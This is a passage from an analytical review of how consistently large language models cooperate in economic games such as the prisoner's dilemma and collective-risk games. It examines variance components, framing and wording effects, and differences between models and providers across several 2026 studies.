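| 8 | 1 | 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005 + 0.00125) | 0.76 |
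| 8 | 10 | 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005 + 0.000125) | 0.80 |

Ninety extra runs in the same context make no visible difference, because the interaction stays at 0.04 however often the models play. Eight runs spread over eight contexts are far more informative than a hundred runs in one. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) describes the same limit in benchmarks where an AI judge grades the answers. If there is only one judge, adding questions can't remove that judge's bias towards some systems.

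Anand also points out that one run per combination is not enough to separate interaction from noise. Each repeated run also has to generate a new answer. In his study, 99.8 per cent of the repeated calls at first returned a stored copy of the earlier answer, which would have made the noise look like zero.

### How large the interaction is in practice

The nearest thing to such an analysis for cooperation is a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. They had five models play ten-round games against copies of themselves in five languages, and multiplied all the payoffs by one of ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000. In standard game theory this scaling should make no difference, because it changes only the units.

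Payoff size made a large difference to some models. Grok 4.20 had the lowest cooperation rate of the five models at the smallest payoffs (27 per cent) and the highest at twice the original payoffs (91 per cent). Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 37 and 45 per cent at every payoff size. The interaction between model and payoff size accounted for three times as much variance as payoff size alone, because the same change in payoffs often raised cooperation in some models and lowered it in others.

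Han and colleagues publish a cooperation rate for each of the 250 combinations, so we can estimate the coefficient. If each pairing of a language with a payoff size counts as one context, the model variance is about 0.023, and the interaction and remaining noise together are about 0.024. A ranking from a single context would have a coefficient of about 0.50, and one from eight contexts about 0.89. These estimates are rough because there are only five models, and the single-context coefficient could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.9.

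They are also likely to be too optimistic as a guide to cooperation in general, because all 50 contexts used the same dilemma and the same story about a criminal interrogation. A coefficient describes only the kind of context the researchers sampled, so a tester who averages over eight paraphrases of one story learns little about how the ranking would change in a different game.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, measured models' preferences about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or losing their memory between conversations, by asking about each in five prompt formats. Only five of his eight models gave enough usable answers for the main analysis. The coefficient for a model's profile of preferences was 0.35. Doubling the number of formats would raise it to 0.52, while doubling the number of repeats would raise it only to 0.38. His figures imply that unlimited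 repeats of the same five formats would raise it only to about 0.42.

Results agreed only when the formats were similar. Models' choices between two outcomes correlated at 0.99 with their predictions of those choices. The same choices correlated at 0.01 and −0.29 with results from two formats in which models said how many points they would give up to avoid or obtain an outcome. A researcher who had used only the first two formats would have concluded that the measurement was nearly perfect.

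With few models, even a careful study may not show whether a ranking is reliable. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) used the five models with complete data to estimate a coefficient of 0.25 for an overall safety score based on four benchmarks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to 0.88. The interaction between model and benchmark made up 59 per cent of the variance he counted.

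The interaction between model and scenario was smaller in *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice assistants, where it accounted for 4 to 18 per cent of the variance in scores.

### If-then profiles

The interaction between model and situation may be the most interesting thing about a model, although generalizability theory treats it as an obstacle to ranking. It can reflect an *if-then profile*, the stable pattern in how behaviour changes between situations that Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda described. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) gives the example of someone who becomes anxious when under stress and outgoing when in company.

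Suppose one language model cooperates 90 per cent of the time with fair partners and 30 per cent with exploitative ones, while another cooperates 60 per cent of the time with both. If the test has equal numbers of each kind of partner, both models score 60 per cent. They differ only in the interaction between model and partner, meaning how much each model's cooperation depends on who it is dealing with. Someone choosing a model to negotiate with strangers would want to know about that difference.

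A strong interaction is only evidence of an if-then profile if it is stable and has the right cause. Suppose a model cooperates 20 points more in workplace stories than its own average and the stories' average would predict. Retesting can help to show why:

| Cause | Same prompts again | Same prompts, options in reverse order | New workplace stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Noise** | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
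| **Bias towards the option printed first** | +20 | −20 | Depends on the order of the options |
| **If-then profile** | +20 | +20 | About +20 |

Repeating the same prompts is the easiest of these checks and the least informative, because both a bias and a disposition would produce consistent answers. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* found that models' questionnaire answers were consistent enough over repeated sessions to identify which model had given them. This rules out noise as the main source of the differences between models, but those differences could still come from answering habits rather than dispositions.

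A pattern can pass all three checks and still be misleading. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, each player's prompt described it as either cooperative or selfish. Qwen3-235B cooperated 7 per cent of the time when told it was cooperative and 80 per cent when told it was selfish. The researchers think the model most likely took "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the police, when they meant cooperating with the other suspect. If so, a tester who took this stable pattern at face value would conclude that the model was acting against the instruction when it was following it.

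### Latent state-trait theory

*Latent state-trait theory* offers a related way to divide up behaviour. In the version that Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, use for human writing, a measurement is the sum of three parts:

measurement = trait + state + error

The trait is a person's stable level, and the state is their departure from it on a particular occasion, for example because of an argument that morning. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between people, and the *occasion specificity* is the remaining share.

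Harry and colleagues took three posts from different forums for each of 1,667 Reddit users and had a language model infer 26 psychological scores from each post. Stable differences between people made up 26 to 28 per cent of the variance, and the other 72 to 74 per cent was within individuals. The team attributes the variance within individuals to people's changing states, but as *Personas Are Not People* (2026) points out, it also includes measurement noise.

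Noise may account for a considerable part of the 72 to 74 per cent. Harry and colleagues argue against this because two methods of analysing the posts gave nearly the same split. But when both methods scored the same trait, their scores correlated at only 0.06 on average. If both were measuring the writer's real state, they should have agreed much more often about which posts were unusually anxious, for example. One score per method for each post is not enough to tell how much of the 72 to 74 per cent is state and how much is error.

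A language model is easier to study in this way, because a tester can recreate an occasion exactly by sending the same prompt in a new conversation. Nothing carries over from the previous conversation unless the system gives the model a memory. The model's "state" is mostly the prompt and the conversation so far. Testing on separate occasions still matters when a provider changes the model but keeps its name. Han and colleagues kept one of their six models out of the main analysis partly because its name did not identify a fixed version.

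### The machine individuality study

The most thorough attempt to separate real differences between models from noise and bias uses word ratings. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on scales such as how positive, concrete or masculine they are. Each model rated each word five times per scale, which produced about 75 million ratings. They then divided the variance on each of 14 scales into the same four parts as above, with words in place of contexts.

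On average, 32 per cent of the variance came from differences between words that all the models agreed on. Another 17 per cent was interaction, meaning that particular models rated particular words unusually high or low. The rest was noise and what Kriegmair and Wulff call bias, a model's tendency to give higher or lower ratings to everything. The interaction ranged from 5 per cent for ratings of how positive a word is to 34 per cent for ratings of its association with men or women. In simulated data without real interaction, the same analysis never gave an interaction above 0.033 per cent.

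A model's rating deviations on one scale were also 1.7 to 3.4 times easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 scales than from another model's. Kriegmair and Wulff call this pattern "machine individuality".

The analysis removes only one kind of bias, though, which is a model's tendency to rate everything higher or lower than the others do. Suppose the models' average ratings for three words are 2, 5 and 8 on a nine-point scale, and one model rates them 3.5, 5 and 6.5. Its overall average matches the group's, so the analysis finds no bias and counts the differences of +1.5, 0 and −1.5 as individuality, although the model may simply avoid extreme numbers. Some of the 17 per cent could come from differences like this in how models use the scale.

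The study is relevant to cooperation mainly for its design. It shows that models can differ reliably in how they respond to particular stimuli, and the same method would work if 25 models each faced 100 dilemmas several times. However, the study included no decisions that affected another player, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences predict behaviour.

The study's term "bias" could mislead in a cooperation test. It refers to a model's general tendency to score high or low, which is what a trait such as cooperativeness would produce. A habit of choosing whatever sounds agreeable would produce it too, so separating the two requires items on which the agreeable-sounding option is the selfish one.

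### Two studies in which models barely adapted

People usually cooperate less when they can't build a relationship with a partner. In an earlier experiment with a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when the experimenters shuffled partners between rounds. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) gave a similar game to five small open models in October 2026. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round under both conditions. Gemma 7B's cooperation rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent, and Falcon 7B's stayed above 87 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini cooperated more when the partners changed, and Phi's rate rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

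This experiment can't show why the models behaved as they did. Cooperation was always option "B" and listed first in the prompt, so a model that answered "B" every time would have looked perfectly cooperative. Each model also played only one series of 100 rounds per condition. In the shuffled condition, the prompt left out the history with a particular opponent, and the opponent had no memory, so the two conditions differed in more than whether the partner stayed the same.

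A second study from the same month, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), used larger models and much better controls. It tested five models in a *collective-risk game*. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds a player can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with a probability that the players know in advance. Contributions are not refunded in either case.

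If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps an average of 36 units at a 10 per cent risk and 4 units at a 90 per cent risk. A group does best by contributing nothing when the risk is below 50 per cent and by just reaching the target when it is above. Human groups in an earlier experiment never reached the target at 10 per cent risk and reached it in half of their games at 90 per cent.

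Four of the five models paid roughly 20 units at every risk from 10 to 100 per cent. Extreme caution could explain that, because a player who found any chance of ending with nothing unbearable would pay even at 10 per cent. But it can't explain what happened when there was no risk at all:

| Average payment per player at zero risk | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, told that only its own payoff matters |
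|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

With no catastrophe to prevent, a payment destroys the player's units and benefits nobody, so neither caution nor generosity is a reason to pay.

The models did react to other players. When Huynh and colleagues paired each model with five scripted partners who always paid 0, 2 or 4, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in payments for every model except Grok. The risk explained at most 5 per cent, even counting its interaction with the type of partner, whereas it would have explained half for a player who always chose the most profitable response.

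### Trait or failure to notice

A model that cooperates equally in every situation has a flat if-then profile. It might have a strong disposition to cooperate, or it might have failed to detect that the situation changed. Its scores would be the same either way. If several models had flat profiles at different levels of cooperation, the generalizability coefficient would also be high either way.

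In the collective-risk game, Claude, Gemini and GPT paid almost the same amount at low and high risk. Huynh and colleagues asked the models in separate conversations whether paying an equal share or paying nothing would earn more on average. These three mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed. They could do the calculation when asked, so ignorance is not a good explanation for their behavior, though they may not have done the calculation while playing.

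Most of the models may have followed a rule such as "pay your share of the target" unless something in the prompt overrode it. This is a simpler explanation than a general concern for others, which doesn't fit well with the payments at zero risk. The researchers' prompt contained a hint at an equal split, but the four models that paid about that much paid no less without it. Huynh and colleagues suggest that models may work out the equal split for themselves, or that training has taught them to contribute their share by default.

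Such a rule might still count as a trait if a model followed it everywhere, but the evidence is against that. Four of these five models also played the prisoner's dilemma of Han and colleagues, where changing only the units of the payoffs altered their behaviour. In the collective-risk game, for example, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed exactly 2 units in every round in 99.7 per cent of cases, even when the best choice had reversed. In the prisoner's dilemma, its cooperation rate ranged from 68 to 87 per cent depending on the units, although the best choice stayed the same. Its constant behaviour was therefore specific to the collective-risk game.

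Models responded to incentives in other experiments too. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, three models contributed more to a public good when the experimenters multiplied contributions by a larger number. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models played a prisoner's dilemma after receiving a score for how similar their partner was to them. When cooperating did more good for the partner at the same cost, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated even with less similar partners, while GPT's behaviour did not change. Responsiveness to incentives may therefore vary between models, which would be another interaction.

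The most useful tests of a flat profile therefore vary whether cooperation helps anyone. An altruistic model could reasonably keep giving when its partners change or its own costs rise, but it should stop when giving helps nobody. Of the five models in the collective-risk game, only GPT-5.6 Luna stopped contributing at zero risk under the original prompt, and even it contributed about as much at a 10 per cent risk as at 90 per cent.

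## The same game told as a different story

Many models react strongly when a game's description changes but its incentives stay the same, even though most models in the collective-risk game barely reacted when the incentives changed. Testers have varied the description by presenting the same game as a business meeting or a chat between friends, stating or omitting the payoffs, multiplying them all by the same number, translating the prompt, and rewriting the record of past rounds.

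Any of these changes can affect the average cooperation rate, the ranking of the models, or both. A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The rank correlations below are calculated from the scores that the studies published for each model.

### Business partners and friends

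Lorè and Heydari ran an early test, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now several generations old. They set four games in five stories and had each model play every version 300 times. One story was a meeting between chief executives, and another was a conversation between friends looking for a compromise. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues reconstructed the cooperation rates for these two stories from the article's charts in *Same Game, Different Story* (July 2026), so the figures are approximate.

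One of the games was a *stag hunt*, in which each player chooses between a safe option and a risky one that gives the highest payoff only if both players choose it. Choosing the risky option counts as cooperation.

| Cooperation rate | Prisoner's dilemma, business | Prisoner's dilemma, friends | Stag hunt, business | Stag hunt, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 9% | 32% | 17% | 34% |
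| **GPT-4** | 0% | 99% | 82% | 100% |
| **Llama 2** | 3% | 91% | 57% | 100% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, both the average level of cooperation and the order of the models changed between stories. GPT-4 was the least cooperative model in the business story and the most cooperative among friends, while GPT-3.5 was the reverse, so the rank correlation is −1. The reversal means little because there were only three models and all of them scored close to zero in the business story. But a tester who used only that story would have missed the 67-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in the friends story. In the stag hunt, GPT-3.5 was by far the least cooperative model in both stories.

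Across all four games and three models, the friendship story raised cooperation by an average of 44 points. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report 31 points because they multiplied every effect by 0.7 to be conservative. They acknowledge that this factor does not estimate the error in reading the charts.

The story also changed how much the payoffs affected GPT-4's choices. In the business version, it never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, usually did in the stag hunt, and always did in a game where cooperating is the best choice for each player. When the story was about friends, it cooperated at least 98 per cent of the time in all four games.

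### Stories without numbers and numbers without stories

The scenarios in GT-HARMBENCH normally describe the outcomes in words. Cobben and colleagues also tested a version that added the payoffs as numbers, and a third that gave only the numbers, with the two moves labelled "Action A" and "Action B". Each model chose for both players, in separate prompts. An outcome is *socially optimal* if it gives the highest total payoff, and an *equilibrium* if neither player could do better by switching alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the socially optimal outcome is for both players to cooperate, and the equilibrium is for both to defect.

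Across 14 models playing the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, adding numbers to the stories raised equilibrium play by an average of 7.7 percentage points and cut socially optimal play by 10.6. In Chicken, each player can be safe or aggressive, and both do worst if both are aggressive. The effect on socially optimal play differed greatly between models. It fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, hardly changed for four others, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast. A difference in intercept alone would have moved all the models by a similar amount, so it doesn't explain this variation.

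Changes of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers ran 13 of the models five times on a sample of the original scenarios, an average of 92 per cent of the answers matched the model's most common answer to that scenario.

Removing the stories altogether had a much larger effect in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in the other games:

| Game | Socially optimal, story only | Socially optimal, payoffs only | Rank correlation over 14 models |
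|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 50% | 3% | 0.50 |
| **Chicken** | 77% | 79% | About 0.85 |
| **Stag hunt** | 59% | 48% | 0.09 |

With bare payoffs, 12 of the 14 models did not reach mutual cooperation in any of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas. Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 98 per cent to zero, and Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 2 per cent to zero. With nearly every model at zero, the test can't rank them, even if their dispositions differ. The rank correlation of 0.50 is almost meaningless here because it depends on the only two models above zero. One of those, GPT-4o, cooperated in both roles in 29 per cent of the games and defected in both in 30 per cent, which is close to what tossing a coin would produce.

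Bare payoffs do not make models more selfish in every game. In Chicken, the average hardly changed, and Grok's score rose from 54 to 92 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and models may recognise this more easily without a story, whereas in Chicken neither choice is always best. Affonso's models also saw only bare payoffs, and some cooperated often, but they played ten rounds and their partners could retaliate.

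The stag hunt results are more worrying for comparing benchmarks. The average fell by only 11 points, but the models' rankings in the two versions were almost unrelated. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 84 to 22 per cent, while Qwen3 30B rose from 38 to 59. Some of this disagreement has nothing to do with cooperation. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 79 to 1 per cent in the stag hunt, but it also fell from 100 per cent to zero in games where one choice is best for both players whatever happens. It was probably choosing the same label regardless of the payoffs.

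The labels and order of the options also matter when a game is told as a story. In games where two players only have to pick the same option, models' rate of matching fell by 10.5 points when Cobben and colleagues shuffled the order. It fell by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

### Changing the units of the payoffs

The experiment by Han and colleagues on payoff size is the cleanest test of whether a model responds to incentives alone, because in theory changing the units should make no difference. The original payoffs were penalties from 0 to 10. The full study covers 12,000 pairs of players, 2,000 for each of six models. These are the cooperation rates of the five models in the main analysis, averaged over five languages.

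| | Penalties × 0.01 | × 0.1 | × 1 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 41% | 38% | 45% | 41% | 40% |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 44% | 54% | 58% | 66% | 65% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 79% | 69% | 77% | 73% | 68% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 48% | 49% | 42% | 40% | 41% |
| **Grok 4.20** | 27% | 44% | 81% | 65% | 87% |
| **Rank correlation with × 1** | −0.30 | 0.20 | | 0.70 | 0.90 |

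At the five multipliers not shown, which lie between 0.25 and 10, the rank correlation with the original order was 0.80 or higher. The order was therefore fairly stable except when every printed number was 1 or less. Most of the change comes from Grok. Without it, the two correlations on the left would be 0.40 and 0.80.

The effect appeared in the first round, before either player had seen the other's move. Grok's first-round cooperation varied by 76 points across the ten payoff sizes, Gemini's by 37 and GPT's by 31. Partners' reactions therefore can't be the main cause in those models.

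The theory predicts no change only if the model cares about nothing but the printed penalties, so a model with consistent values could still behave this way. Suppose it also places a fixed value *m* on loyalty. When the penalties are multiplied by *λ*, cooperating adds 2*λ* to the model's own penalty if the other suspect cooperates and 4*λ* if the other suspect defects. A model that cooperates only when *m* exceeds this increase should cooperate less as *λ* grows. Qwen's small decline fits this explanation, but GPT and Grok cooperated more. To explain Grok's rise, the model would instead need a fixed reluctance to protect the other suspect, and its concern for that suspect's penalty would have to outweigh this reluctance once the penalty is large enough.

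Neither explanation accounts for the results at the larger multipliers. Grok cooperated 88 per cent of the time at a multiplier of 10, 65 per cent at 100 and 87 per cent at 1,000. A trade-off between a fixed value and a growing penalty can push behaviour in only one direction. Han and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that models handle numbers below 1 differently because such payoffs are rare in text. That could explain the changes on the left of the table, but not the dip at 100.

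### Changing the language

The same experiment shows how far the models' order depends on the language of the prompt. These cooperation rates are averages over all ten payoff sizes:

| | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 41% | 43% | 24% | 57% | 42% |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 80% | 66% | 57% | 55% | 46% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 71% | 73% | 76% | 71% | 84% |
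| **Qwen3-235B** | 46% | 37% | 47% | 46% | 42% |
| **Grok 4.20** | 74% | 80% | 84% | 60% | 59% |
| **Average** | 62% | 60% | 57% | 58% | 55% |
| **Rank correlation with English** | | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

GPT's cooperation rate varied by 34 points across languages and so did Claude's, but in different directions. GPT was the most cooperative model in English and the fourth most cooperative in Chinese. The average across models varied by only 8 points, so a researcher who pooled them would have concluded that language hardly matters. Language alone accounted for 1.5 per cent of the variance in cooperation rates, while the interaction between language and model accounted for 17 per cent.

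These prompts differ in more than language. The Chinese and Arabic versions list the outcomes as penalties but tell the players to maximise their reward, an error Han and colleagues kept so their prompts would match an earlier study's. French and Vietnamese are therefore the fairer comparisons with English. Their rank correlations with English, 0.60 and 0.70, suggest moderate agreement, but with five models even 0.70 could easily arise by chance.

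### Rewording the instructions and the record

Writing a test prompt also involves many small choices that testers rarely think about. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) varied three of them in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. It described the moves in standard game theory terms ("Cooperate" and "Defect"), in moral terms ("cooperate fairly" and "exploit"), or in terms of risk. It presented the earlier rounds as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. It gave the player's persona, which was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table.

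Their follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two versions when a model played against a copy of itself. An asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Moral, risk or standard terms** | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
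| **Format of past rounds** | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |
| **Layout of the persona** | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |

The format of past rounds made a clear difference only for GPT-5.2. The layout of the persona mattered far more. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98 per cent of the time when its persona was a paragraph and 23 per cent when it was a bulleted list. The table gives differences without each model's cooperation rate, so it can't show whether the models' ranking changed, but a change that moves one model by 78 points and another by 8 could easily reorder them.

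Some of these effects were larger when a model played against a copy of itself. Switching from paragraph to list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed strategies, but by 75 points against a copy with the same persona, probably because each player also reacted to the other's new behaviour. For DeepSeek, the effect was smaller against a copy.

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) gave 82 models the same choice in two wordings. Everyone in the world must choose A or B. Those who choose A always survive, while those who choose B die if fewer than half choose B. The first wording states this directly, and models chose B in 4.3 per cent of trials. The second says that those who chose B will die if more than half choose A, and that everyone will survive if more than half choose B. With this wording, models chose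 B in 68.8 per cent of trials.

The order of the 11 model families tended to reverse between the two wordings, with a rank correlation of −0.63. DeepSeek's models chose B most often under the first wording and least often under the second. But six families never chose B under the first wording, which means much of that order depends on small differences.

Wang and Zhang treat B as the cooperative option, but this is doubtful because everyone also survives if everyone chooses A. The second wording also never states outright that A is safe. Models may not have inferred this, in which case the experiment measured comprehension more than willingness to cooperate.

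Wording can also change how closely models follow a suggestion. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), seven models played a common-pool game with a suggested default choice. Models followed the suggestion less closely when it was phrased as permission. This happened at all six defaults, including the one that was best for the group. A tester who had tried only that default could have mistaken weaker compliance for weaker cooperation.

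### Whether a framing effect is an error

Researchers disagree about what these results mean. One side regards framing effects as measurement error, for the following reasons:

1. The players, moves and payoffs define a game.
2. Two prompts with the same players, moves and payoffs therefore present the same game.
3. A cooperation score should depend only on the model and the game.
4. If the score changes with the prompt, the change is error.

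Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues take roughly this position. Others argue that a story carries information about the partner and which norms apply, and that responding to this information is part of being cooperative.

The second step is open to challenge because payoffs in game theory stand for everything a player cares about, and the numbers in a prompt may not. In one GT-HARMBENCH scenario, two psychiatrists running the same drug trial can respect informed consent or cut corners on it to recruit patients faster. The payoffs cover only the psychiatrists, although the patients bear much of the harm. If a model cooperates in the story but defects when given only the payoffs, the reason may be the harm to patients, which the second version leaves out.

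The third step fails for some games even if players are entirely selfish. Suppose a stag hunt pays each player 5 if both take the risk and 3 if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player gets 0 and the other gets 2. With a probability *p* that the partner takes the risk, the expected payoffs are:

risky option: 5*p*

safe option: 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p*

Taking the risk is better if *p* is above one half. A selfish player who expects friends to take the risk 80 per cent of the time and business rivals 30 per cent should therefore take it with friends but not with rivals. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, however, defecting pays more at every *p*. A story that raises *p* then gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate, but it does give a reason to a player who wants to return kindness.

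Those who see framing effects as error rightly object that if any change in behaviour can count as a response to information, no result could show that a test is unreliable. The information view is only worth holding if it makes predictions. For example, it should predict that different phrases for the same relationship have similar effects, and that models that cooperate more in a story also expect more cooperation from their partner.

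Consistency alone is also not a good standard, because a model that ignored the prompt entirely would be perfectly consistent. GPT-3.5 changed less between the business and friendship stories than the other two models, mainly because it rarely cooperated in either.

Both views treat any effect of a *neutral rewording*, such as turning a paragraph into a list, as error, because the rewording adds nothing about the partner or the norms. Ye and colleagues similarly class the persona's layout and the format of past rounds as irrelevant to claims about cooperation, but the framing of the game as relevant. Changing the units of the payoffs is also neutral, unless the model has fixed values of the kind described above. The errors can be large enough to hide real differences between models, but testers can reduce them by averaging over many equivalent wordings.

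A *change of language* is harder to classify. Prompts in Vietnamese might lead a model to expect a Vietnamese partner and apply different norms. But if models had learned similar norms for each language, their cooperation should tend to rise and fall together, and Vietnamese was the language in which Claude cooperated least and Grok cooperated most. Providers' training might have taught their models different norms, but nothing in the experiment favors that over the simpler explanation that models are sensitive to wording. Until someone shows that models' expectations of their partners also change with the language, it is safer to treat these differences as error.

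Replacing "business partner" with "friend" is the best case for the information view. The partner's identity is part of the situation, and most people would think it odd to treat a friend exactly like a competitor. People also cooperated more when Liberman and colleagues changed only a game's name. But GPT-4's jump from 0 to 99 per cent could be a response to the word "friend" rather than to the relationship. A tester could check by describing a friend who has cheated in every previous round and a business partner who has always been fair. A model that uses the information should cooperate more with the business partner, while one that reacts to the word should still cooperate more with the friend.

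## Whether a model that cooperates in one game cooperates in another

Unlike rewording a game, switching to a different one changes what a player gives up by cooperating, whom cooperation helps and what can go wrong. Switching games is therefore a harder test of whether language models have a general tendency to cooperate.

The largest game study of language models does not report the kind of correlations between games that Reigstad and colleagues calculated for people, although anyone could calculate them from its public raw data. Its published averages are only indirect evidence of whether a model that cooperates in one game cooperates in another.

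### Cooperation and trust in 38 games

Affonso sorted 38 games into eight categories, including cooperation, trust, negotiation and auctions. Each model's cooperation rate, between 1.5 and 71.5 per cent, is a single figure for ten of these games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, a commons dilemma, a game about splitting a restaurant bill, and one about whether to visit a bar that may be crowded.

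For the nine larger models, that rate mostly reflects how they played the prisoner's dilemma. They played only against scripted opponents, and the design has 13 scripts for each version of the prisoner's dilemma but three for each of the other games, so about 52 of 70 matches were prisoner's dilemmas.

Some of the labels are also questionable. In the commons dilemma, players keep whatever they take unless the total exceeds 70 units, when everyone gets nothing. Units left behind don't grow, so this is a game about dividing 70 units. It has the same structure as the Nash demand game, which Affonso counts as negotiation. In that game, two players each claim part of 100 and get nothing if their claims add up to more. In the harshest prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 6 points between them, while a defector facing a cooperator earns 7 and the cooperator none. A player who cared only about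 the joint total would therefore defect against a cooperator.

Affonso reports that trust varies in parallel with cooperation. The trust index, which runs from 0 to 1, is lowest for GPT-5 Nano (0.03), which also cooperated least, and highest for Claude Opus 4.5 (0.66), which cooperated 70.4 per cent of the time. But across the seven providers, average cooperation and average trust correlate at only about 0.1. The correlation rises to about 0.8 without Meta, which is represented by one model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a cooperation rate of 19.9 per cent and a trust index of 0.59. One model can hardly settle how closely trust and cooperation are linked, but Llama shows that a model can have a high trust index and still cooperate little.

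### How much depends on the provider

The published rates only weakly support Affonso's claim that the provider is the dominant predictor of cooperation. The provider accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance in these rates between the 25 models, but sorting the models at random into groups of the same sizes would account for 25 per cent on average, and for 40 per cent or more about one time in eight.

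The four larger Claude models form the clearest cluster, each cooperating between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent of the time. Anthropic's smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, cooperated about 40 per cent of the time. Part of this gap may come from their partners, because the smaller models also played one another, including the ones that hardly ever cooperate.

Affonso gives enough detail to estimate how much partners' moves contribute to the gap between two models' cooperation rates. After the first round, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 68 per cent of the time and Haiku 37 per cent, but Opus was responding to a cooperative move 72 per cent of the time and Haiku only 50 per cent. Opus cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a defection. For Haiku the figures were 68.5 and 5.1 per cent. If Haiku had kept these response rates but faced the same mix of moves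 as Opus, it would have cooperated about 51 per cent of the time, which removes almost half of the gap. This adjustment may be too large, because partners that reciprocate cooperate more with a model that cooperates.

The trends between generations are also less regular than they first appear, and how one version of a model plays seems to be a poor guide to how the next will play. OpenAI's fall from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent starts with a "mini" model and ends with an even smaller "nano" one. The mini models alone fell from 50.3 to 38.5 and then 6.3 per cent, while the full-size models went from 53.7 (GPT-4.1) to 23.0 (GPT-5.3) and back up to 48.4 (GPT-5.4). Google's smaller Flash models rose steadily, but its larger ones dropped from 56.2 per cent with Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

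### Final rounds and reciprocity

Patterns of final-round play do not follow providers neatly either. Some Claude models keep cooperating, the newest Gemini models stop, and GPT-5 Nano never cooperates in any round. But OpenAI's GPT-4.1 behaved like the Gemini models, with its cooperation rate falling from 47.1 per cent in round nine to 1.5 per cent in round ten, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 60.9 to 32.2 per cent.

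Affonso suggests that Claude Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, but its responses to partners suggest that its cooperation is more conditional. Opus cooperated 93 per cent of the time after a partner cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a partner defected. At those rates, it would reach its final-round rate of 57 per cent if about 59 per cent of its partners had cooperated in the round before. Its cooperation rate barely changed between rounds nine and ten, from 55.6 to 56.9 per cent, so Opus may have kept copying its partners as if the last round were like any other. The final-round figures also pool different games and opponents, so the 57 per cent could combine games in which Opus always cooperated with others in which it never did.

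### Cooperation and bargaining

Affonso also concludes that cooperation and bargaining are "orthogonal", meaning that how much a model cooperates does not predict how hard it bargains. The evidence is that models bargaining with one another demanded between 32 and 51 per cent of the money, whatever their cooperation rates.

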